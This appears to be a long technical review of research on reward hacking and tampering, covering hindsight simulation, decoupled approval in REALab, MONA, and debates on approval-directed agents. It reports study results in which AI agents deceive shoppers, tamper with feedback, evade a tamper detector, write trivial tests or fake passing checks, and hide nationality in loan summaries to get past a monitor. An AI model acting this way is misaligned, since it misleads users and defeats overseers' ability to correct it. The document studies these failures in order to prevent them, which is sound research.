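A chatbot trained with partial hindsight can still deceive users about the alternatives. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too, and the customer bought the $950 model. A judge who checked that purchase would find that it had adjustable racks, but could not tell that the customer had overpaid.

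### Results with simulated customers

The researchers built three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each option has a price and eight features. A feature may be present, absent or unspecified. For each chatbot model, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They tested the trained models on 1,200 further scenarios.

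The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7b. Ratings are normalised, and true utility is on the scale from the shopper example, where buying nothing scores 0.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

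With immediate feedback, PPO produced slightly higher ratings than DPO but significantly lower utility. With partial hindsight, the two algorithms reached the same utility. Ratings were much lower but much closer to what customers gained. Liang and colleagues report that RLHS also improved utility over RLHF in the restaurant and course tasks.

The last row shows a test of whether RLHS needs a strong world model. The small chatbot model simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70-billion-parameter model, but most of the benefit remained.

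Training on the shopping task also affected results on unrelated tests. The harm from RLHF and the benefit from RLHS both carried over to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise fabricated content, Llama-3-8b's accuracy on question answering was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after RLHF and 0.58 after RLHS. On TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness, its average accuracy on questions about hallucination was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. Its refusal rate for requests for private information was 0.62 before training, 0.58 after RLHF and 0.71 after RLHS. The harm from RLHF was often small, and scores on two TrustLLM measures rose slightly after RLHF.

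### Results with people

The hundred people whose ratings fell once they learned the outcome were half the participants in a study with ten shopping scenarios. The other hundred went through the same steps with a chatbot trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8b trained with DPO, and participants read answers generated in advance. After the second rating, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

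| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost equal, so a company that looked only at those would have no reason to prefer the better one. These ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

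This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can help real people, because no participant's feedback went into the training. The setting was narrow, though. The purchases were hypothetical, each took about five minutes, and a single fact largely determined whether the product was suitable.

In another study, thirty people evaluated each of ten scenarios to test whether the simulated customer behaved like real ones. The model chose the store the majority preferred every time, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, because a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

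### When errors in the world model are harmless

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors don't depend on the chatbot's output, so the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate them. This is true for any given purchase if the world model doesn't take the conversation as input. But the chatbot also influences which purchase the customer makes, and the world model may be less accurate for some purchases than others.

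Let $m$ be the chatbot's message and $\pi^H(a\mid m)$ the probability that the customer then makes choice $a$. If that choice has true utility $u(a)$ and the world model overestimates it by $e(a)$, the expected reward is

$$\sum_a \pi^H(a\mid m)\,[u(a)+e(a)].$$

If the world model's error is the same for every choice, it adds a constant to the reward and can't affect which message is best. If the error differs between choices, the chatbot may get more reward by steering customers towards the choices the world model overrates.

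In an invented example, one television is suitable and worth 0.6 to the customer. A cheaper one is worth -1 because it lacks 8K, but would be worth 1 if it had 8K. If the world model gives a probability $p$ that the cheaper television has 8K, that television's predicted utility is $2p-1$, which exceeds 0.6 when $p$ is above 0.8. The chatbot's wording cannot raise $p$, which is an advantage over immediate ratings. But if $p$ is already above 0.8, training will teach the chatbot to recommend the wrong television.

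Random errors are less dangerous, because they tend to average out over many examples. This may partly explain why the small world model worked so well. The researchers drew each product's features at random, which probably left few consistent errors for the chatbot to learn. With real products, a world model might make consistent errors, such as overrating well-known brands.

The judge sees the conversation alongside the outcome, so the conversation can also influence the reward. If two chatbots lead to equally good purchases, the more flattering one might still win the comparison. Even with a perfect world model, rewarding outcomes might bring back multi-step hacks.

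### Simulating the customer's decision

The simulated customer has to read the conversation, because advice works by changing the customer's decisions. Errors in simulating the customer can therefore depend on the chatbot's words, even when the world model's errors don't.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message based on everything said so far. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

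On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 points too high for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points too high for those who didn't. Real non-buyers expressed resistance in 25.1% of the messages tested, while their simulated versions did so in 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error but hardly changed the difference between buyers and non-buyers.

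The simulator invented almost no purchases, so these errors would not necessarily produce false sales in RLHS, but they could still make pressure look too effective. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. The 95% agreement in the RLHS study doesn't rule this out, because the study assigned its participants a shopping goal. Chen argues that people in such studies can't lose interest the way real customers do.

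A simulator may also miss the effect of a chatbot's manner. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, had eight language models predict whether people would cooperate with AI agents in a repeated game. The 42 players cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with an agent designed to be agreeable and in 54.5% with one designed to be extraverted. The models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. They also gave too much weight to what players said. When players broke their word, the models' accuracy was 0.65 without the conversation and 0.17 with it. A chatbot trained against a simulated user with such weaknesses could learn to exploit them.

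### Simulators that read the reply

Related methods put the chatbot's words directly into the forecast. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a reply according to how the rest of the conversation might go. To simulate this, a language model plays a user with a goal and continues the conversation. This suits tasks in which the user has to clarify what they want, but it loses the separation between the chatbot's words and the forecast that RLHS relies on.

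*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the longer-term effects of advice on society. Its forecaster takes a prompt and a reply, then generates chains of events that might follow, with an estimated likelihood and severity for each. It also describes how these events might affect particular groups. The model that wrote the reply uses this feedback to revise it, and can then train on the improved version.

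With GPT-4o as the judge, the rewritten replies beat those from step-by-step reasoning in 95% of cases on AdvBench, a set of mostly short and direct harmful requests. They won in 61% of cases on WildGuardMix, which includes harmful requests hidden in long stories. Sun and colleagues suggest that the stories made consequences harder to predict. Users wrote those stories, but the forecaster also reads the model's reply, so training could produce replies that mislead it in the same way.

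## Decoupled approval, which rates an independently drawn action

A designer can also skip the simulation and have an overseer rate the proposed action itself. In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an agent that makes every choice this way and called it "approval-directed". The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

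A goal-directed agent picks the action whose outcome scores best. In chess, it plays the strongest move it can find, while an approval-directed agent plays the move its overseer would think strongest. Christiano accepted that the weaker of the agent and the overseer limits the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions, because an action has to look good to both.

### The case for rating actions

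Christiano argued in the 2015 Arbital essay *Abstract approval-direction* that rating an action takes much less wisdom than rating a future. Someone who scores whole futures may have to judge societies that no one alive would understand, while an overseer who rates actions needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose the agent has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer can favour the box that is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence, without knowing where it is.

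Approval should also make an agent easier to correct. If the overseer would rate shutting down highly, the agent shuts down, even when it calculates that continuing to run would do more good. Unlike the TI-considering agent that avoids its user, an approval-directed agent has no reward function to protect, and it will change its own decision procedure if its overseer would approve.

Christiano also expected mistakes to be milder. If the overseer is careless, the agent does careless work, which people can notice and fix unless the overseer happens to approve of actions that conceal the problem. An agent with the wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from its designers.

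The rating scale still matters. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It also believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the ratings instead reflect the stakes, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.999, so the agent takes the detour.

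Christiano proposed giving the overseer AI assistants, and improving the agent and the overseer together, to raise the limit set by the overseer's understanding. This works only if AI systems can explain actions nearly as well as they choose them. If a drone learned to fly by trial and error, even a weak explanation of one of its motor commands may be hard to produce.

A sceptic of Christiano's training programme, iterated distillation and amplification, doubts that its algorithms would work well but suggested in 2026 that approval direction may be worth keeping without them. The argument starts from a comparison by Abram Demski. Just as an observation-utility agent gives a low score to rewriting its utility function, an approval-directed agent gives a low score to brainwashing its overseer, because it judges the plan by what the overseer would think of it now.

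People sometimes behave this way. Someone who takes pride in being honest and admires a friend who values honesty usually won't trick that friend into thinking well of them, even if the trick would work. They imagine the friend's disapproval as soon as they think of the trick.

The reassessment acknowledges two obstacles to building a machine like this. A capable AI might evaluate billions of plans, expressed in terms of a world model that people can't read, so a learned imitation of the overseer would have to rate them. The imitation might diverge from the real overseer, and it would struggle to judge ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Human pride is some evidence that this kind of motivation is compatible with general intelligence, but the sceptic has no method for training it into an AI.

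### Separating the question from the action

An agent can't learn to predict approval without some real ratings, and it may be able to corrupt those. *Concrete approval-directed agents* (Christiano, Arbital, 2016) contains an early safeguard. The agent proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the other 1% of cases, a second learner may challenge the proposal. If it does, a person scores the action instead of the system carrying it out, and the agent has to propose another. A scored action therefore can't influence its own score through its effects on the world.

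Uesato and colleagues built a similar separation into standard reinforcement learning and called it decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, receives the overseer's rating of the other, and learns only from that rating. The two actions may be the same by chance.

If the action the agent carries out inflates the ratings, the inflated rating goes to the independently drawn action it asked about, so tampering gets no special credit for the inflation it causes.

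### Corrupt-feedback decision processes

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, assumes that rewards reach the agent intact. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues dropped this assumption in *REALab* (2020). Their corrupt-feedback Markov decision process adds a set of questions the agent can ask, a set of possible answers, and a corruption function $c$. Each step works as follows:

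1. In state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and submits a query $k$.
2. The world moves to a new state, $s'$.
3. The user gives a true answer, $\delta(s,k)$.
4. The agent receives $c(s',k,\delta(s,k))$, which may differ from the true answer.

With approval feedback, the query $k$ is an action, and $\delta(s,k)$ is how much the overseer approves of taking it in state $s$. Uesato and colleagues assume that this approval is accurate enough for myopic training to produce the highest long-run return.

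No learning method can handle every possible $c$. Nik Khah (2026) explains why in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, using a game in which one of two buttons earns a point. After a few rounds, the scorekeeper's reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped, or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same reports forever, so playing longer can't show which is true.

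Uesato and colleagues therefore consider only corruption that shifts every rating by the same amount:

$$c(s',k,d)=d+c_{s'}.$$

The shift $c_{s'}$ can depend on the state that the agent's action has produced, but not on which question the agent asked.

### Why a uniform shift cancels

The main algorithm, DA-PG, is a small change to policy gradients, a family of methods that make an action more probable in proportion to the reward it receives. Let $\theta$ be the adjustable numbers that define the policy $\pi_\theta$, and let $\alpha$ be the size of each learning step. The update is

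$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,[\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s).$$

The last term is the direction that makes the queried action $k$ more likely. If $k$ is always the action taken, this becomes ordinary approval learning.

To find the average update, average over both draws. The shift depends on $a$ and the gradient depends on $k$. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

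$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The final factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\sum_k\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

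So on average, the agent learns the same thing as it would have from uncorrupted ratings. The overseer doesn't have to recognise tampering, since the proof works for any accurate approval $\delta$. In ordinary approval learning, $a$ and $k$ are the same action, so the shift and the gradient are not independent and the first step of the proof fails.

### Working or tampering

Suppose the agent can either work or tamper. Working earns an approval of 1 and tampering earns 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. Under ordinary approval learning, tampering gets a rating of 10 and working gets 1, so the agent learns to tamper.

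With decoupled approval, there are four possible combinations.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

A question about working gets a rating 1 higher than a question about tampering, whichever action the agent takes. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average rating is $10p$ for tampering and $1+10p$ for working.

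This holds only on average. For a policy with a single parameter, the log-odds of tampering, the average decoupled update at $p=0.5$ lowers that parameter by $0.25\alpha$, but individual updates range from $-5.5\alpha$ to $+5\alpha$. The agent therefore needs many samples before the average effect becomes visible. The average update is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, so an agent that almost always tampers learns very slowly to stop.

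Uesato and colleagues ran this two-action problem 100 times from random starting points. With DA-PG, the agent chose to work on more than 80% of steps in 95 runs. In the other five, it started with such a strong preference for tampering that it never explored enough to learn. With ordinary approval learning, the agent didn't pass 80% in any run. They also tested both methods on 1,000 random problems with ten states and four actions each. DA-PG earned more than 80% of the approver's true return in all of them, while ordinary approval learning did so in 35%.

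### A hidden correlation in Q-learning

A second algorithm, DA-QL, applies the same idea to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating. Independent draws are not quite enough for this method. The draws are independent under any one policy, but the policy changes during training, so questions about tampering are more common at times when the agent is tampering.

Suppose the agent tampers with probability 0.9 for half of its training and 0.1 for the other half. Tampering then raises the average rating by 9 in the first half and by 1 in the second. Nine in ten questions about tampering come in the first half, and nine in ten about working come in the second, so the average answer is 8.2 for tampering and 2.8 for working. Tampering looks better even though working had the higher average rating in each half.

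DA-QL corrects for this by making updates larger for questions the agent rarely asks. In the example, both halves then count equally, the averages become 5 and 6, and working is ahead by 1 again. DA-QL favoured working for more than 80% of steps in 98 of another 100 runs of the two-action problem. Without the correction, it did so in 15.

### When the corruption depends on the question

Real tampering may not shift every rating equally. For example, an agent might persuade its overseer that tampering is a good idea, which would raise the ratings for tampering but not for work. The table compares several kinds of corruption in the two-action case.

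| Effect of tampering | Average rating for tampering | Average rating for working | Working is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every rating | $10p$ | $1+10p$ | Always |
| Replaces every rating with 10 | $10p$ | $1+9p$ | If $p<1$ |
| Reverses the sign of every rating | $0$ | $1-2p$ | If $p<0.5$ |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of tampering | $10p$ | $1$ | If $p<0.1$ |

In the last case, an agent that tampers on more than one step in ten will learn to tamper more. If the bonus were 1,000, the threshold would be one step in a thousand. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that these break the guarantee. They suspect, but have not proved, that decoupling could still work if the agent rarely chooses them. The thresholds in the table are consistent with this.

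An agent can also persuade the overseer without taking the action. The overseer has to look at a proposal to rate it, and Christiano warned in Arbital that an agent may learn to propose actions that distort the overseer's judgement merely by being viewed. If a misleading description adds 10 to its own rating, the comparison is 10 against 1 whatever the value of $p$. Decoupling prevents an action from raising its own rating through its effects on the world, but it doesn't protect against a persuasive proposal. In the shopper example, clever wording could still lower $q$.

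Christiano once recommended passing every proposal through a slightly less capable AI filter before a person saw it. Arbital records that he had dropped the idea by 2016 because the more capable learners might find ways to communicate with the filter.

Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder. The overseer has to rate actions that the agent may never carry out, so it can't rely on the hindsight that made ratings more accurate in the shopping experiments.

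### The REALab experiment

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects called registers. The main type of register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them stores the feedback. Moving one block corrupts the next piece of feedback, and moving the other corrupts all later feedback.

In the Unlock Door task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

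The approver was a neural network from an agent that had already learned the task from the true rewards. It rated each action by its estimated return, minus the average over all actions, and did not account for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampered if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
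|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained directly on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent disturbed the registers in 6% of episodes even though it had nothing to gain from them. DA-PG disturbed them at the same rate, so its remaining tampering may well have been accidental.

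Switching from standard reinforcement learning to myopic training on approval reduced tampering the most. The myopic agents had no reason to seek out a register, but if they came across one on the way to the apples, they would tamper with it to get a high rating and then carry on with the task. Decoupling greatly reduced this opportunistic tampering.

The results are averages over only two random seeds. For the approval-based agents, tampering rates differed by less than 3% between seeds and returns by less than 1. In both pairs of agents, decoupling changed the tampering rate by more than the difference between seeds. The difference in return between DA-PG and ordinary approval is too small to mean much.

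Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising tampering directly. They trained a detector that missed no tampered episodes when they tested it on a separate agent, then penalised a standard agent whenever the detector suspected tampering. The penalised agent eventually learned to evade the detector by spinning between the two blocks and moving each one a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector's cut-off.

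In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling made little difference. All the approval-based agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes. The approver for this task had learned to disapprove of tampering, which may have been enough by itself to keep tampering rare.

REALab does not fully satisfy the uniform-shift assumption, so decoupling can work somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof. The experiments are a much weaker test of whether it would work with people, because the approver had learned from the true rewards and answered a new question at each of roughly 100 million training steps. No human overseer could answer that many questions. The experiments also did not test what happens when an agent finds errors in the overseer's judgement.

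### Language models

Apparently no one published a language model trained with decoupled approval in 2025 or 2026. The closest work may be a test by Farquhar and colleagues, who describe the two methods as conceptually related. They rated a language model's action by letting a frozen model finish the task, but the action they rated was the one the model had taken, rather than one drawn independently.

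A chatbot's reply is both its action and the text the overseer reads. Rating a second, independently drawn reply protects the rating from the effects of the first, but the second reply can still flatter or mislead the overseer.

Coding has a similar problem. In the test environment of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a language model can edit the program that scores its code, and may replace the real checks with print statements that always pass. Suppose the model wrote two solutions and received a score for only one. Decoupling would help only if the scorer could judge that solution without running it with the same editing access, because otherwise the solution could still rewrite its own tests.

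Another approach is to give the agent evidence about whether its feedback is reliable. Nik Khah tried this with language models in the two-button game by adding an independent record of one round's actual payout, which was enough to show whether the scorekeeper was honest. The three larger models, all older open-weight systems, had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. They correctly identified a lying scorekeeper at least 93% of the time. But the largest, with 72 billion parameters, also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. An agent that ignored feedback based on such judgements would discard many honest ratings.

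## Far-sighted approval with short-sighted training

Decoupled approval stops an action from inflating its own rating. Farquhar and colleagues worked on a different problem, in which one step sets up a reward that arrives at a later step. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on the reward for its own step. That reward includes an overseer's rating of how useful the action seems for what comes later, so the agent can still learn to work towards distant goals.

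The MONA paper compares the strategies people understand to the area lit by a spotlight. While much research on oversight aims to widen the spotlight, MONA is designed to keep the agent inside it, so that the overseer doesn't have to recognise a bad strategy to discourage it.

### Replacing the future with a forecast

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ that maximises

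$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step. Because of the second term, a step that earns nothing by itself gets credit for the rewards it makes possible. The first step of a multi-step hack gets credit in the same way.

MONA removes that term and maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval must not depend on what happened after the action.

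Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer awards 0.1 if the tests are correct, without checking whether they are thorough. The program earns up to 1, depending on the share of the tests it passes. It would pass 60% of a thorough set and all of a trivial one. With no discounting, writing the tests gets the following credit.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
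|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA removes that pressure but doesn't push the agent towards thorough tests. Unless the overseer also rates thoroughness, the quality of the tests depends on the model's existing habits.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Theorem 3.1 formalises this with causal influence diagrams. It uses the criterion from Everitt and colleagues' work on incentives, which is whether a path runs from the agent's decision through a variable to something the agent maximises. In the theorem's diagram, $s_i$ is the state that action $a_i$ leads to directly.

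| Training | What the agent has an incentive to control when it chooses $a_i$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Every state from $s_i$ to $s_T$ and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$ |
| MONA | Only $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ |

The proof traces the arrows in the causal diagram, where the action affects the next state, each state affects the one after it, and each state also affects the reward at that step. Ordinary training adds up all those rewards, so every later state lies on a path from the action to something the agent maximises. Under MONA, the later states and rewards still exist, but no path leads from them to the two quantities used to train $a_i$.

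The agent is still rewarded for approval, so it still has an incentive to make its overseer expect good results. The theorem also covers only the incentives that this training creates. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may have acquired a "character" from other training, and may pursue hacks that its reward doesn't encourage.

They also proved that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn. If the approval equals the future reward that some expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. It can do better than the expert, which a perfect imitator could not, because at each step it picks the best action assuming the expert will take over afterwards.

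Both results concern the measured reward. If an agent can hack that reward, an overseer who bases approval on a perfect forecast of it will approve the first step of the hack. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer forecasting progress towards what the designer wants instead.

### Code with self-written tests

The first experiment resembled the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness. The researchers trained on 649 problems, held out another 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

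Both methods used the same feedback. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the code. Rating each step separately was therefore not enough to prevent the hack.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times. The test used an already sorted list, and the agent's code returned it unchanged. A small penalty on long code added to the incentive, since leaving out the sorting function made the code eight characters shorter and reduced the penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the agent usually wrote code that returned a constant.

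The MONA agent sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on the tests the agents wrote for themselves, but higher on tests that neither had trained on. It had also tried hacking during training, but the training didn't reinforce those attempts.

Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They think this subtly affected what the agent tried. The experiment is good evidence that MONA can block a hack that an agent would learn under ordinary training, but it provides little evidence of how often agents learn such hacks.

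### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The researchers generated the applications so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent earned 1 for a matching decision and lost 1 otherwise. Without nationality, the most it could average was

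$$0.7(1)+0.3(-1)=0.4.$$

Across five seeds, the MONA agent reached roughly that limit. The ordinary agent went well past it, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both agents. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. Ordinary training had taught the agent to put hidden information about nationality in its summaries.

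To test whether this hack needed two steps, the researchers had a frozen model make the decisions from the summaries. Early in training, the ordinary agent had little advantage over the frozen model, so most of the hack's effect came from the summary alone. The advantage then grew, which suggests that the agent had learned to coordinate its two steps.

The monitor's penalty didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still left it out and passed the information on covertly. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

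Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, but settled into competitive bidding under both methods.

### Noise and longer horizons in Camera Dropbox

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the grid described earlier, in which the agent should score once but can block a camera and score twice. In most experiments, the grid is four by four and contains two boxes and a hole. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it delivers and loses 0.01 for each step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps.

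Here the researchers could vary the accuracy of the approval and the optimisation horizon, both of which were hard to vary with language models. They calculated the approval from a policy that delivers a single box, then added random noise to make it less accurate. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. MONA uses a horizon of one step, while ordinary reinforcement learning uses the whole episode.

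With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent delivered one box as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used the released data to confirm the contrast, finding hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0.0% for MONA.

Noise mostly made the one-step agent less competent, partly because the differences in reward are small. A state $d$ steps from delivering the box is worth about $1-0.01d$, so a step towards delivery and a step away from it differ by only about 0.02. One of the noise levels had a standard deviation of 0.9, which would easily hide such a difference. An agent with a longer horizon can plan as far as the actual reward of 1 and depends less on the approval.

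Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon let the agent do the task well without hacking. That horizon depended on how difficult the hack was. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the horizon could be longer when the hack was more complicated. A developer who doesn't know how many steps a hack takes would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

Removing the approval also made the agent less capable, and it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. But it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval did, so using a poor forecast can be less safe than using none.

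A small change in horizon can change reward abruptly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns -91. A short-sighted agent can also carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the first step looks good on its own. They therefore don't guarantee that MONA prevents multi-step hacks, although they consider accidental ones much less dangerous than those found through active search during training.

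The two methods differed in the same way when the researchers trained a neural network with PPO, averaging ten trials per method. The researchers then started MONA training with a policy that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and learned to deliver one box in about as many steps as it needed when starting from scratch. Three runs gave similar results. Since this agent began by using the hack every time, MONA can't work only by keeping agents from discovering it.

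### The cost of limiting plans to what an overseer understands

In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. The move, now known as Move 37, turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer who didn't foresee its value wouldn't approve of it.

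Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a surprising move that leads to a win is good. With a flawed reward, a surprising strategy that scores well may be a discovery or a hack, and people may not be able to tell which. Designers who use MONA give up some discoveries to avoid the hacks. MONA agents will almost always get less measured reward than ordinary agents, even when they do better by the designer's standards, as they did in the coding task.

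The limit is looser than it may sound, because an overseer can often recognise a good plan without being able to invent it, and the agent can explain its proposal before the overseer rates it. The agent can also act faster and on a larger scale than any person. But explanations give the agent another way to win approval for a bad action.

Single-step hacks remain possible under MONA. In the coding task, the agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA did nothing to prevent this, although the penalty on long code discouraged it.

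How much an agent can do in one step therefore matters a great deal. An overseer can probably judge a single click, but a step that spans an entire software project may contain a complicated hack. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can accurately evaluate. They acknowledge that this could severely constrain an agent with strongly superhuman abilities.

### Ngo's objections

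Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 essay in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training. Ngo mainly objected that it gives up a lot of capability without clearly improving safety.

Part of the argument is mathematical. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, there is an ordinary reward function that favours the same behaviour:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

For example, suppose an overseer gives an approval of 0.9 for picking up a key and 1 for using it to open a door, which ends the task. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the equivalent rewards are $0.9-0.9(1)=0$ for the key and 1 for the door. The approval for picking up the key already includes the value of opening the door. An agent trained on either the approvals or the rewards may need to think about the door when it decides whether to pick up the key, so training it one step at a time doesn't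 necessarily stop it from thinking ahead.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed with that conclusion but defended the training method. He argued that a small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophic outcome score best, while a small mistake in approval probably won't. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points by going in circles, which a person rating its actions would not have approved of.

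Ngo replied that approval has the same problem once it is good enough to train a capable agent. If gaining power would help an agent collect more berries, a supervisor who wants berries and correctly predicts this will approve of gaining power. Shah expected the supervisor to object when they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo answered that a supervisor who noticed this could also penalise it through ordinary rewards. They agreed that their main disagreement was whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences.

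The later MONA experiments don't refute the equivalence, because Ngo's formula changes the rewards the ordinary agent receives, whereas both agents in the experiments received the same rewards. Only the ordinary agent learned to hack. So when developers train on the feedback they already have, their choice of training method can determine whether the agent learns to hack.

Ngo also considered the burden on the supervisor. AlphaGo's developers only needed to recognise a win, and having to understand the value of every move in advance could have delayed the program by years or decades. Shah replied that nobody can wait a century to see how a long-term plan turns out, so someone has to make predictions anyway. AI assistance might also make the supervisor more capable than the agent it trains. If the agent were more capable, Shah didn't expect myopic training to be much better, if at all, than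 ordinary training at making the agent generalise as intended.

In another of Ngo's examples, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, reads the predicted propaganda and is persuaded by it. A vaguer prediction might be harmless, but Ngo doubted that it would be detailed enough to train an agent for complex work such as building a rocket. In that work, the value of making a particular bolt depends on the later design.

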